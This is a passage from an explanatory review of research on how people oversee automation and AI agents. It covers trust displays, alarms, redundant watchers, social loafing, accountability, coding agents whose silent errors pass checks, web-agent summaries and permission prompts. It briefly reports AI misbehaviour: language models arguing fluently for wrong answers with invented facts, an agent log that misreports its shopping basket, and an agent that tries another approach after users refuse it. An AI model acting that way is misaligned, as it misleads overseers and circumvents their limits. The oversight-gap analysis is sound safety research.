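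Adding the time of the report undid most of this benefit. Wright and colleagues had predicted that too much information would overload people, but participants who saw the times reported less time pressure and frustration than those who saw only the reason, which does not suggest overload. The researchers' other explanation is that the times were ambiguous. The display showed that a report was four hours old but not what that meant for the decision, and on this explanation people who were unsure deferred to the agent. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. If ambiguity was the problem, a further group shown the same times with an interpretation, such as "four hours old, probably out of date", should have accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

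People's opinions of the agent would have been a poor guide to choosing the best display. The group that saw only the reason made the fewest mistakes, but it gave the agent the lowest average trust score, 54.4 on a questionnaire that runs from 12 to 84, and found it the least usable. The group that also saw the times gave the highest average trust score, 61.6.

The second experiment shows why it matters to count both kinds of mistake. Even when the suggestions came without a reason, people accepted only one wrong suggestion in six, far fewer than in the first experiment. But they also rejected almost a third of the right suggestions, and correct decisions fell from 14.1 to 13.2 out of 18. The d′ values are similar in the two experiments, while c changed from clearly positive to slightly negative. Seeing the events on both routes seems to have made people much more willing to reject the agent's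 suggestions, but not much better at telling good ones from bad. This comparison is loose because different people took part and the suggestions came with different information.

In the second experiment, the groups did not differ significantly in how many wrong suggestions they accepted. A reason could add little when the map already showed every event, and a longer message took more effort to check. The people who saw the times accepted the most wrong suggestions this time, but with 20 people per group this could be chance.

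### Explanations and stated confidence

RoboLeader's reasons helped because they showed what its suggestions were based on, even when the suggestions were wrong. A language model's explanation may instead hide the weakness in its answer. The model can argue fluently for a wrong answer and make up the fact that the argument needs, as it did in experiments by Wen and colleagues, so the reader sees no gap to investigate.

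Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model also provided sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. People can check a claim against sources, and they can spot a contradiction without knowing the subject. Better models presumably contradict themselves less often, so readers will get fewer such warnings.

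In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its standard explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra text did not make the answers more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the probability that the model assigned to each answer, people's confidence moved closer to the model's actual accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

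A confidence display helps people catch errors only if it shows lower confidence for wrong answers than for right ones. If a model answers 100 questions, gets 90 right and displays "90% sure" beside every answer, its confidence is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the reader find the ten errors.

Even a display that does this can make reviewers less effective, because they may check the answers it doesn't mark as doubtful less carefully. Suppose a reviewer normally catches half of all errors. With a confidence display, she checks the doubtful answers carefully and catches 90% of their errors, but skims the rest and catches only 10%. If the display marks 70% of the errors as doubtful, she catches 66% overall. If it marks only 40%, she catches 42%, fewer than without the display. In this example, the display has to mark more than half of the errors to help. Anyone installing such a display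 therefore needs to know what share of the errors it fails to mark.

The best recent evidence for confidence displays is the 2026 trial in which doctors did better when they saw accuracy ratings beside ChatGPT's diagnostic recommendations. The same doctors also saw benchmark results, so the trial can't show which of the two helped. The language models behind the ratings may also easily recognise errors that a researcher has inserted, yet share the mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself. The ratings would then falsely reassure doctors about those mistakes.

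An AI can also express doubt in words. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a first-person expression of uncertainty, people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. This seems to be because they followed fewer wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. If a model opened every answer this way, the wording would soon stop helping people tell which answers to doubt, as happens when a model always reports 90% confidence.

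### Alarms and automatic monitors

An alarm spares people from watching for failures themselves. Researchers call acting when the alarm sounds "compliance" and carrying on with other work when it is silent "reliance". False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, because people learn to ignore the alarm, while misses should mainly reduce reliance, because people learn to keep checking even when it is silent.

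Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this division in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007). Thirty-two students did a tracking task while an imperfect aid helped them monitor a system. An aid that often missed problems seemed to affect only reliance. One that often gave false alarms affected both compliance and reliance, and it hurt overall performance more. After many false alarms, people apparently start to doubt the aid both when it sounds an alarm and when it is silent.

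This creates a dilemma for designers, because false alarms are often the cheaper mistake. An alarm should sound when the expected cost of staying silent exceeds the expected cost of interrupting someone:

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

If a missed failure wastes an hour and a false alarm wastes two minutes, the alarm should sound whenever the probability that something is wrong is above 2/62, or about 3%. Many of the warnings will then be false. This threshold is correct if people respond to every alarm, but if they start ignoring alarms, they will miss real failures too. One way around this is to use a quiet signal for a possible failure and a loud one for a likely failure, so that people can match their response to the likelihood of failure.

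In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined 35 results from 20 studies and estimated that an aid becomes worse than none when its reliability falls below about 70%. Reliability affected performance more when people were busy, presumably because they had less time to check for themselves. *Teammates Instead of Tools* also mentions 70%, but as the level an aid must exceed for people to keep using it, which is a different threshold because people may keep using an aid that worsens their performance.

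The 70% figure is a rough average and a poor standard for monitors of rare failures. If one action in a hundred is faulty, a monitor that never sounds an alarm is 99% reliable. The figure also treats misses and false alarms alike, although Dixon and colleagues found that they have different effects. RoboLeader was right only two thirds of the time, below the 70% figure, yet in the first experiment people who saw its reasons averaged 15.7 correct decisions out of 18. Nobody did the task without RoboLeader, so these people might have done even better alone. They could also compare its suggestions with messages from the commander, and people with a second source of information can probably tolerate a less reliable aid.

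### A robot that reads people's reactions

People often react visibly to a robot's error before they report it, and sometimes they never report it. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, built a robot arm that uses these reactions to detect its own errors.

Two cameras track the person's facial movements, and a microphone picks up speech. A program checks whether the person looks like someone reacting to an error, and flags a possible error if they do for more than half of a four-second window. A language model, GPT-4, looks for spoken reactions that suggest an error without clearly reporting one. The robot responds to a possible error only if it is moving or has moved within the past three seconds. It then pauses and asks a question such as "Is everything going according to plan?" If the person answers that all is well, the system temporarily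 becomes less sensitive to facial reactions.

Fourteen people worked with this robot, and another fourteen worked with one that relied on people to report errors. Both groups built a bench from pipes and then directed the robot to pack food and office supplies into separate boxes. The robot made two planned errors in each task, such as fetching the wrong pipe or putting a jar of nuts in with the office supplies.

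| Average detection delay | Assembly | Packing |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that waits for reports | 11.22 s | 6.74 s |
| Robot that reads reactions, all errors | 8.98 s | 4.78 s |
| – errors it picked up from reactions | 7.70 s | 5.44 s |
| – errors that people reported | 9.77 s | 4.04 s |

The robot that read reactions detected errors about 2 seconds sooner in both tasks, which is useful for a moving machine. Reading faces and voices may not account for the whole gain, though. In the packing task, errors that the robot detected from reactions took longer to detect than errors that people reported, but the difference was not significant. People also appeared to report errors sooner when working with this robot than with the other one. Stiber and colleagues suggest that the robot's questions encouraged them to speak up.

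The way the study sorted the errors could also explain the faster reports. Suppose four people would report an error after 5, 7, 9 and 15 seconds, an average of 9. If the robot detects their reactions after 8 seconds, only the first two report the error, and the average for reported errors falls to 6 seconds although nobody has spoken sooner. Survival analysis would avoid this by treating the other two as not yet having reported when the robot interrupted them. For the assembly task, the difference in reporting speed is also too small to be significant in the two-sided test the study describes.

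The delays for errors detected from reactions end when the system first suspects an error, so they don't include the time the robot takes to ask its question and get an answer. The robot is already paused during that time, so it is unlikely to do further damage, but the person has to wait longer for the error to be corrected.

The robot with cameras detected all the errors in both tasks, while the other robot detected all of them in assembly and 91.7% in packing. These percentages cover only errors that participants said they had noticed, and the researchers excluded anyone who noticed none. The cameras therefore help the robot detect errors that people notice but might not report. One participant had not planned to report an error, doubting that the robot could fix it, and another felt uncomfortable telling the robot it was wrong. But if a busy supervisor doesn't notice an error, the cameras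 will have no reaction to detect.

Stiber and colleagues don't report how often the robot asked its question when nothing was wrong. Participants took these false alarms well, and some thought the robot asked only when it was unsure. But they spent an average of 50 minutes in the study, including the questionnaires and an interview. People who work beside the robot every day might find the questions tiresome, or get used to answering "yes" without looking up. Their faces might also show less as the robot's errors became familiar, leaving the system fewer reactions to detect.

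## How training, responsibility and the number of watchers affect detection

An organisation that can't redesign an agent can still change who watches it. Aircraft have two pilots, and many screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, because one person may catch what the other misses. A second watcher often helps, but usually less than it would if the two people missed things independently, and some experiments found no measurable benefit.

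### What a second watcher should add

If one person catches 70% of failures, a second who is equally good and works independently will catch 70% of those the first missed, so together they catch 91%. A third such person would raise this to 97.3%, according to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024).

This calculation counts a failure as caught if either person flags it, so false alarms add up too. Suppose each person wrongly flags 10% of correct actions, like the checker of expense claims in the earlier example. Together they will wrongly flag 19%. If the first person worked alone but flagged more readily, until they too wrongly flagged 19%, they would catch about 82% of failures. So more than half of the second person's 21-point contribution comes from the pair flagging more actions, which one person could do with less total work.

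The figure of 91% also assumes that neither person relaxes because the other is there. If each extra person lowered everyone's hit rate by 15 percentage points, two people would catch 80% of failures, three 78%, and four 68%, which is less than one person would catch alone. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) describes a similar calculation by Scott Sagan, who argued that adding people to guard a hazardous facility could make it less safe.

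Finally, the calculation assumes that a failure one person misses is no harder than usual for the other. When their misses tend to coincide,

share missed by both = m² + r × m(1 − m)

where m is the share that each person misses and r is the correlation between their misses. With m at 30%, the pair misses 9% if r is 0 and 30% if r is 1, when the second person adds nothing.

Suppose a quarter of an agent's failures come with a convincing explanation. Each person catches 10% of these and 90% of the others, still 70% overall. Even if neither relaxes because the other is watching, the pair catches only 79% (r is about 0.57). It would take ten people like them to reach the 91% that two independent watchers achieve. Adding someone who sees different evidence would help more. In the drone crews' cyber-attack, for example, a second person watching the map could have helped more than a second reader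 of the pilot's messages.

### Groups that receive the same wrong advice

Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, tested how wrong AI advice affects groups. Seventeen people in virtual-reality headsets watched a dim landscape from a drone and had 2.5 seconds to decide whether each object was a target. A coloured marker showed the verdict of either a fast or a slow AI. The fast AI answered immediately and was right 78% of the time, while the slow one took roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time. The researchers later combined the recorded answers into simulated groups, weighting each answer by how long the person had taken.

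| Correct decisions | Fast AI | Slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person, AI right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| Group of eight, AI right | 99.0% | 100% |
| One person, AI wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Group of eight, AI wrong | 74.1% | 100% |

People using the fast AI were wrong about 13% of the objects it got right and about 50% of those it got wrong. Because everyone got the same advice, their mistakes clustered on the same objects.

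Baker and colleagues go further and argue that instant advice makes people err together, whereas a delay gives them time to look for themselves, so their errors cancel out in a group. The group scores are poor evidence for this plausible claim. If eight people make a two-way choice independently and each is right half the time, their majority vote will also be right half the time, so the fast group's 74% is better than independence alone would produce. If each is right 61% of the time, the vote will be right about 73% of the time, far below the slow group's 100%. The weighting by response time may account for much of both results, and the researchers report no correlation between people's errors.

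The perfect score is also based on very few cases. Each AI advised on about 150 objects, so the slow one was wrong about roughly 15. The researchers cite more than 11 million simulated decisions, but these reuse the same 17 people's answers about the same objects. The slow AI was also more accurate, so people may have treated its advice differently because of its accuracy rather than its speed. Testing a slow AI that was right 78% of the time would separate the two explanations.

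### Pairs who check less

Social loafing means putting less effort into a task when working in a team than when working alone. In the 2016 experiment by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 36 people each did three jobs in a simulated chemical plant control room. One job was to check an automated system's diagnoses, and a full check meant opening two readings. Half did this alone. The others learned that a partner was checking the same diagnoses and that only the team's result would count.

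In Cymek's 2024 experiments, people's only task was to search for a letter E in noisy images that imitated mammograms. Each block of 80 images had 9 targets. In the first experiment, partners could not see each other's marks. In the second, the person who inspected second saw marks that supposedly came from the first inspector. These marks were complete and correct for three blocks and missing from the last one, as if the partner had grown tired.

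| | Person working alone | Each member of a pair | Pair together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant, full checks of 144 | 112 | 85 | 125 |
| Image search, marks hidden, targets of 9 per block | 3.58 | 4.47 (first), 4.10 (second) | 6.38 |
| Image search, marks shown, targets of 9 in the last block | 3.21 | 4.00 (first), 3.05 (second) | 6.06 |

In the chemical plant, each member of a pair made a quarter fewer checks than a person working alone, and the two together did not make significantly more checks than that one person. If both members had checked as often as people working alone, and independently of each other, the pair would have covered about 137 diagnoses. People in pairs did not report being less motivated. The study had only nine pairs, so it could easily have missed a modest advantage for pairs. It also measured only checking, because the automation never failed.

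*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two similar experiments that included real failures. People in pairs who expected to be evaluated only as a team checked less and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even with both members' results combined, a pair did no better than one person.

The image searchers, by contrast, did not loaf when their marks were hidden. Pairs found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for people alone and the 64% that two such people would find independently. Pairs exceeded 64% because each member found slightly more than people working alone, but that difference was not significant and may be chance. The partners' computers weren't connected, so participants only believed they were working in pairs, and their results were paired later in the analysis.

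When second inspectors could see marks, they spent less time on each image than first inspectors (7.0 seconds versus 8.9), but neither their time nor their detections differed significantly from those of people working alone. They did raise fewer false alarms (0.4 per person versus 1.6), so they may have become more reluctant to add their own marks.

Having other work to do may explain why people loafed in the chemical plant but not in the image search, just as it explained why people missed faults on the gauges. Cymek describes another multitasking experiment in which people who received a highly reliable partner's results checked far less, though the pairs still caught more defects than individuals did. In a proofreading study, people spent less time and missed more errors when they followed a very reliable first reader, but not when they followed a less reliable one. An AI that is nearly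 always right resembles the very reliable reader, so it is the kind of partner most likely to encourage loafing.

Pairs have had similarly disappointing results in professional-style cockpit tasks. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone. Crews were just as likely to miss an event that the automation had failed to announce, and just as likely to follow a wrong instruction that other information contradicted. The experiment did not measure how often people checked, so it can't show whether crew members made less effort because they had a partner or whether both believed the same machine.

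### Checking after a robot

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in*, replaced the first inspector with a robot. Forty-two students looked for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults in 320 images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the other half received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected, with red marks on the defects. The robot's marks were perfect until the last quarter of the images, when it missed 5 of 24 defects.

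People working with the robot found 3.3 of those five defects on average, while people working alone found 4.2. Yet both groups uncovered about the same area of each board, spent about the same time on it and said they had tried hard, so measuring only how much they checked would not have revealed the problem. The researchers suggest that people working with the robot kept searching as before but paid less attention to what they uncovered. They compare this with airline pilots who looked at the autopilot's mode display but failed to notice that the mode was wrong.

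The result is fragile, since the reported p-value of 0.029 fits a one-sided test and a two-sided test would probably miss the usual threshold. The low-prevalence effect could also explain it. For three quarters of the session, the robot group encountered no unmarked defects, while the other group encountered 72. Isolating the effect of a robot partner would require another group that saw the same marks but was told they came from ordinary software.

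People and the robot together still found more defects than people alone. In the last block, the robot found 19 of the 24 defects and the person found another 3.3 on average, for a total of 93%, whereas people alone found about 80% over the whole experiment. If the people working with the robot had stayed as alert as those working alone, the total would have been about 97%.

An earlier experiment that Cymek and colleagues summarise found even less sign of loafing. People worked alone, with another person or with a robot to fill gift bags with cotton balls, and their speed and accuracy did not differ between solo work and teamwork. Those paired with the robot tended to report the least effort, but reported effort is weak evidence about detection, as the circuit-board study also shows through the opposite mismatch between effort and performance.

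### Making people answer for what they miss

If people loaf because nobody will know who missed a failure, they should loaf less when each person's contribution can be identified. The 2018 experiments tested this by telling some pairs to expect individual feedback afterwards. People in these pairs checked about as often and found about as many failures as people working alone, and the pairs regained an advantage over individuals. This is unusually good evidence because the experiments varied whether people expected feedback and measured both how often they checked and how many failures they found.

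Holding people accountable seems to help less when they already take responsibility for the outcome. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Holding the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also links the benefit to people perceiving that they were accountable.

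In *Accountability and automation bias*, another experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people did make fewer errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Unlike a wrong instruction, a failure that nobody noticed may leave no record for someone to question later, so an employer who wants to hold people accountable for missed failures first needs another way to find them.

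In interview studies that Cymek cites, health workers said that during double checks of medicine doses, each person felt less responsible and people deferred to authority. For example, a junior nurse who sees a senior colleague's calculation may doubt her own answer before she doubts his. Interviews can't measure how many errors this causes, but they give a reason to have the junior person calculate first, or without seeing the other result.

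A team could also make each of two people solely responsible for checking half of the agent's work, instead of having both check all of it. Suppose that when both check everything, loafing cuts each person's hit rate from 70% to 52.5%, the 25% reduction seen in the 2018 experiments. Together they would catch 77% of the errors if their misses were independent. Dividing the work would catch more if having less to check raised each person's hit rate above 77%. But if they didn't loaf when both checked everything, they would catch 91%, and dividing the work would probably be a mistake.

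### Warnings and practice with failures

Training can tell people that a machine fails or let them experience it failing. In the crew experiment by Skitka and colleagues, training about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed but not the number of unannounced events they missed. This may be because an instruction prompts people to remember the warning and check the instruction against their other instruments, whereas with a silent failure they have to remember to check, unprompted, while doing something else. Trust-calibration training also did not clearly help the drone crews recover from their pilot's errors.

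In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people supervise a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some of them met wrong diagnoses during training. These people later compared more of the aid's diagnoses with the underlying data, though they still did not check everything they needed to. People who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked little. The experiment is good evidence that exposure to wrong diagnoses increases checking, but 24 people are too few to establish how many errors that exposure prevents.

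Experiencing a failure teaches people that failures can happen and what one looks like, which could help them recognise the next one. But it may also teach them to look for the wrong thing. Someone who has trained on AI reports containing invented figures might start checking every figure and still overlook a missing section.

The benefits of practice could also fade during months without a failure. Airport X-ray systems counter this by inserting fake threats into the images of real bags, so that screeners regularly have threats to find. An employer could similarly plant known errors in a small share of an agent's work, which would also measure what share of them reviewers catch. The planted errors would have to resemble the agent's real ones, and before the work went out, someone would have to remove any that the reviewers missed.

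### Human-likeness, rank and blame

A machine's appearance or title could affect how closely people check it, but the experiments mostly don't measure this. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, 31 people guided simulated aircraft around a danger zone with advice from six AI agents. Each agent had a human-like or machine-like picture and one, two or three stars on its uniform. All six made the same proportion of mistakes.

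The odds that people accepted advice were about a third lower for machine-like agents than for human-like ones, and 56% higher for low-ranked agents than for high-ranked ones. The study counted accepted advice as trust, whether the advice was right or wrong. People who accepted more advice from human-like agents might therefore have missed more of those agents' errors or just rejected less of their good advice. The study also counted ignored advice as distrust, although someone guiding eight aircraft may have been too busy to respond.

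The findings on rank are weaker still, because participants did not see the three-star agents as more like leaders than the one-star agents. They did blame high-ranked human-like agents more than low-ranked ones after failures, by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale. But people assign blame once a failure is known, so this difference is little help in predicting who will notice the next one. Responsibility might be more relevant, because people who feel less responsible may also check less. In an earlier experiment that the study summarises, people felt less responsible beside a robot supervisor than beside a robot peer or subordinate. In another, trust in human-like agents fell less after mistakes, which would be a disadvantage if the mistakes continued. Neither finding shows that people caught fewer errors.

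People behave differently after they notice a machine partner failing. In *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* (Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues, 2023), 54 people played two rounds of a game in which they and a simulated robot moved boxes out of a house. For half the players, the robot failed in the second round by breaking boxes, putting them in the wrong place or fetching them out of order. Most of these players mentioned the robot's performance, or their loss of trust in it, when they explained why they had changed strategy.

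Their average trust fell from 4.1 to 1.4 on a five-point scale, while the other group's barely changed. Their average time to answer the robot's calls for help rose from 15 to 30 seconds, while the other group became faster. These times varied enormously between people, and how often players asked the robot for help did not change significantly. Ignoring a robot that drops boxes may have been sensible, since players could carry light boxes without it and earn the same basic points.

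In other jobs, a call for help may be the first sign of a new problem. If people have learned to put off answering calls from a robot that used to drop boxes, they may also be slow to discover that it has blocked the exit.

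## Language-model agents at work: who catches the errors, and when

A language-model agent is a system built on a large language model that takes actions through software tools over many steps. It is harder to follow than a drone pilot, whose actions the crew's photographer can track by watching the aircraft. When asked to fix a bug or plan a trip, the agent may open files, run commands and fill in web forms for several minutes while the person who assigned the job does something else.

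Long runs give errors more chances to occur. If each step independently has a 1% chance of going wrong, a run of 10 steps has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and a run of 100 steps about 63%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes several ways a single error can spread. An agent that copies the wrong address for a supplier may keep and reuse it (contamination), so that an order, an invoice and an email all go wrong (a cascade). Correcting the address book afterwards doesn't recall the email, so the paper treats effects that remain after a repair as a separate problem.

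The record of a run is also often too long to read. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test in which five cooperating agents had to name the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, about half an hour's reading, to produce two city names.

Many organisations keep agents' runs short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the work. Short runs give errors less room to spread, but someone has to attend to the agent at every stop. How much attention an agent will need is hard to predict from its accuracy. Two systems that differed by 0.3 points in accuracy needed people to review 39.2% and 29.6% of the work to reach the same reliability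 target of 76%, presumably because one system's errors were easier to pick out for review.

### Code that passes its checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people write Python functions with a coding agent. Each person did six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, had an error that the automatic checks caught in another two, and had a silent error that passed the checks in the last two. The researchers warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, try it on their own inputs and question the agent before handing the work over.

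Participants corrected the silent error in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. This figure depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose, because the success rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners corrected 17% of the errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

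Participants rarely suspected the errors they missed. In 34 of the 43 tasks they handed over with an error still in place, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had corrected the error, so a manager who rechecked only work that people felt unsure about would miss most of the faulty code. Asking people how thoroughly they had checked would work a little better, because of the sixteen who corrected one silent error and missed the other, ten said they had been more thorough on the task where they succeeded.

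People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they corrected the error and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes probably went into the repair, so the difference overstates how much longer they searched. When they corrected the error, they also spent more of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. The rate of typing did not differ between successes and failures, so it would be a poor measure of diligence.

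People corrected 10 of 36 silent errors in the first half of the study and 18 of 35 in the second. Between the halves, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had turned out. The improvement fits the earlier finding that people check an aid more after they have experienced its mistakes, but the study had no group without feedback, so practice with the tasks could also explain it. Average confidence hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

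A visible failure may make people more alert, but perhaps only until they see a correct result. When a silent error came in the task straight after a visible one, people corrected 12 of 24. When a task with correct code came in between, they corrected 1 of 11. The evidence is thin because the 11 tasks came from six people and different tasks appeared in different positions. Across all tasks, people corrected about 39% of silent errors before a visible failure and 40% after one.

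### Answers from a web agent

Programmers can test code by running it, but an answer that an agent has put together from several websites is harder to test because the person may have to repeat the search. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 12 people each, of how people check such answers from Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its plan, its actions and screenshots of the pages it visits.

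In the first study, employees of a large technology company gave the agent three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed the estimate, but none of them arrived at the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents pay a different price. Only two people realised this, one because Magentic-UI prompted them to consider it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

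Reading the log did not always help. In another task, the agent had put three items in a shopping basket, according to the log. The participant believed this, but the basket contained only two. Someone had to check the basket itself to find the error, just as a drone crew under cyber-attack had to check the map.

In the second study, the researchers wrote three kinds of summary by hand and asked people whether the agent's finished answers were correct. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist listed the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions.

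| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

The percentages imply that people correctly judged about 36 of 69 wrong answers and 33 of 36 right ones. Treating these as hits and correct acceptances gives a d′ of about 1.4 and a c of about 0.7, so people could tell good answers from bad ones to some extent but were reluctant to reject answers. The calculation is rough because the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct judgement for some tasks. The three summaries can't be ranked with much confidence because each came with different questions.

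People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it can show that the agent visited the right website without showing that it read the wrong price there. The checklist drew attention to what the answer depended on. One person valued it because it stated what the agent couldn't find, which the other summaries left out.

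Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an interface around the checklist and tested it in the third study. People found errors faster with it, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy barely changed (0.18). Among people who missed an error, those using the new interface were more confident that the agent was right than those using the old one, by 0.85 standard deviations. The study had only 12 participants, so it could have missed a useful gain in accuracy. But if a company's staff review faster and feel surer with the interface, that isn't good evidence that they are catching more errors.

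### Permission before each action

Both of these studies mainly concern finished work. Many agents also ask for permission while working, for example before running a command or deleting a file. This arrangement worked well when people had to confirm a drone's labels for soldiers, but they had only about two dozen labels and could judge each one from a photograph. Users of coding agents can face hundreds of requests in a session, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026).

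Many people stop reading permission prompts. Before testing a new permission system, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked its 16 participants about their habits. Only three said they read the prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, but people have little reason to exaggerate their own carelessness.

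How often people approve harmful requests would be a more useful measure than the overall approval rate, which will be high whenever most requests are harmless, whether or not anyone reads them. Frequent approval isn't good evidence of trust either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may keep approving out of habit or fatigue, or because they need to get on with their work. Refusing requests can also leave people unsure whether the agent is respecting their limits, as happened to one participant when the agent tried another approach after several refusals.

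Even a careful reader may learn too little from an approval prompt. Someone asked to approve the command "python3 setup.py" sees a routine software installation, but the file it runs could contain anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and finds that the way people reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompts did not explain what the command would do to the files, with some reports in both groups. These figures leave out harmful commands that users refused, so they can't show how well prompts work when people use them.

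Developers have responded by making agents ask for permission less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes Anthropic's report that it cut permission prompts by 84% by letting its coding agent, Claude Code, act without permission inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer. If someone carefully reads only ten prompts in a session of 100, the same cut would leave 16 prompts, of which they could still read ten. But the 84% figure counts interruptions and doesn't show whether people catch more errors. A correctly configured sandbox stops the agent from damaging files outside it, but the agent can still make a wrong calculation inside it without asking anyone.

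Another option is to approve the agent's whole plan instead of each step. This takes less time, but a good plan can still be carried out badly. In the aquarium task, a person could approve the plan "Find the prices and compare them" without any hint that the agent would later guess one of the prices. *Options, Not Clicks* tests a third approach, in which "Always Allow" applies only within a boundary, such as emails to addresses at one company. This reduces the harm from a careless click but doesn't make the person better at noticing errors.

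### One scientist and a team of agents

Participants in the user studies worked with unfamiliar agents for about an hour. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) followed one scientist through more than 50 hours of real laboratory work. The scientist used a powerful X-ray source at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York state to map how tiny rods pack together in a thin film. A lead agent took the scientist's instructions and assigned work to four others, which ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and produced live plots. All five agents ran on the language model Claude Opus 4.8.

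There were three experiments, some weeks apart. Afterwards, the researchers used another language model to search the complete transcripts for corrections, meaning messages in which a participant established that an earlier claim or action was wrong. For each of the 392 corrections, the model identified who had introduced the error, who had caught it and who had reported the fix. The agents introduced 335 of the errors and the scientist introduced 21. No message introduced the other 36.

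| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subordinate agents' errors that someone caught | 24 | 64 | 57 |
| – caught by the agent that made them | 8 (33%) | 14 (22%) | 17 (30%) |
| – caught by another subordinate agent | 1 (4%) | 11 (17%) | 2 (4%) |
| – caught by the lead agent | 12 (50%) | 31 (48%) | 23 (40%) |
| – caught by the scientist | 3 (12%) | 8 (12%) | 15 (26%) |
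| Lead agent's errors that someone caught | 53 | 73 | 64 |
| – caught by the scientist | 12 (23%) | 4 (5%) | 11 (17%) |

The scientist caught a minority of the agents' errors in every experiment, but these included some that the agents had missed because they lacked a sense of what the results should look like. In the third experiment, the scientist had set the smallest distance between measurements to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. The scientist then noticed on a plot that the measurements still fell on a 0.05 mm grid. The setting was correct, but the program wasn't applying it. The scientist also spotted curves fitted to data that had no valid peak, and a drift towards measuring the wrong kind of structure.

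Agents more often found problems in code and logs, which they could read far faster than a person. In the third experiment, the agents produced about 2.6 million tokens of output, or roughly 1.9 million words, which would take well over 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The agents also caught nearly all of the scientist's errors, such as a wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten.

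The table shows shares of the errors that were caught, not of all errors, because the researchers could count an error only if someone had caught it. If another 40 errors by the subordinate agents had gone unnoticed in the third experiment, the scientist would have caught 15 of 97 errors, or 15%, instead of 26%. The whole team would have caught 59% instead of the apparent 100%.

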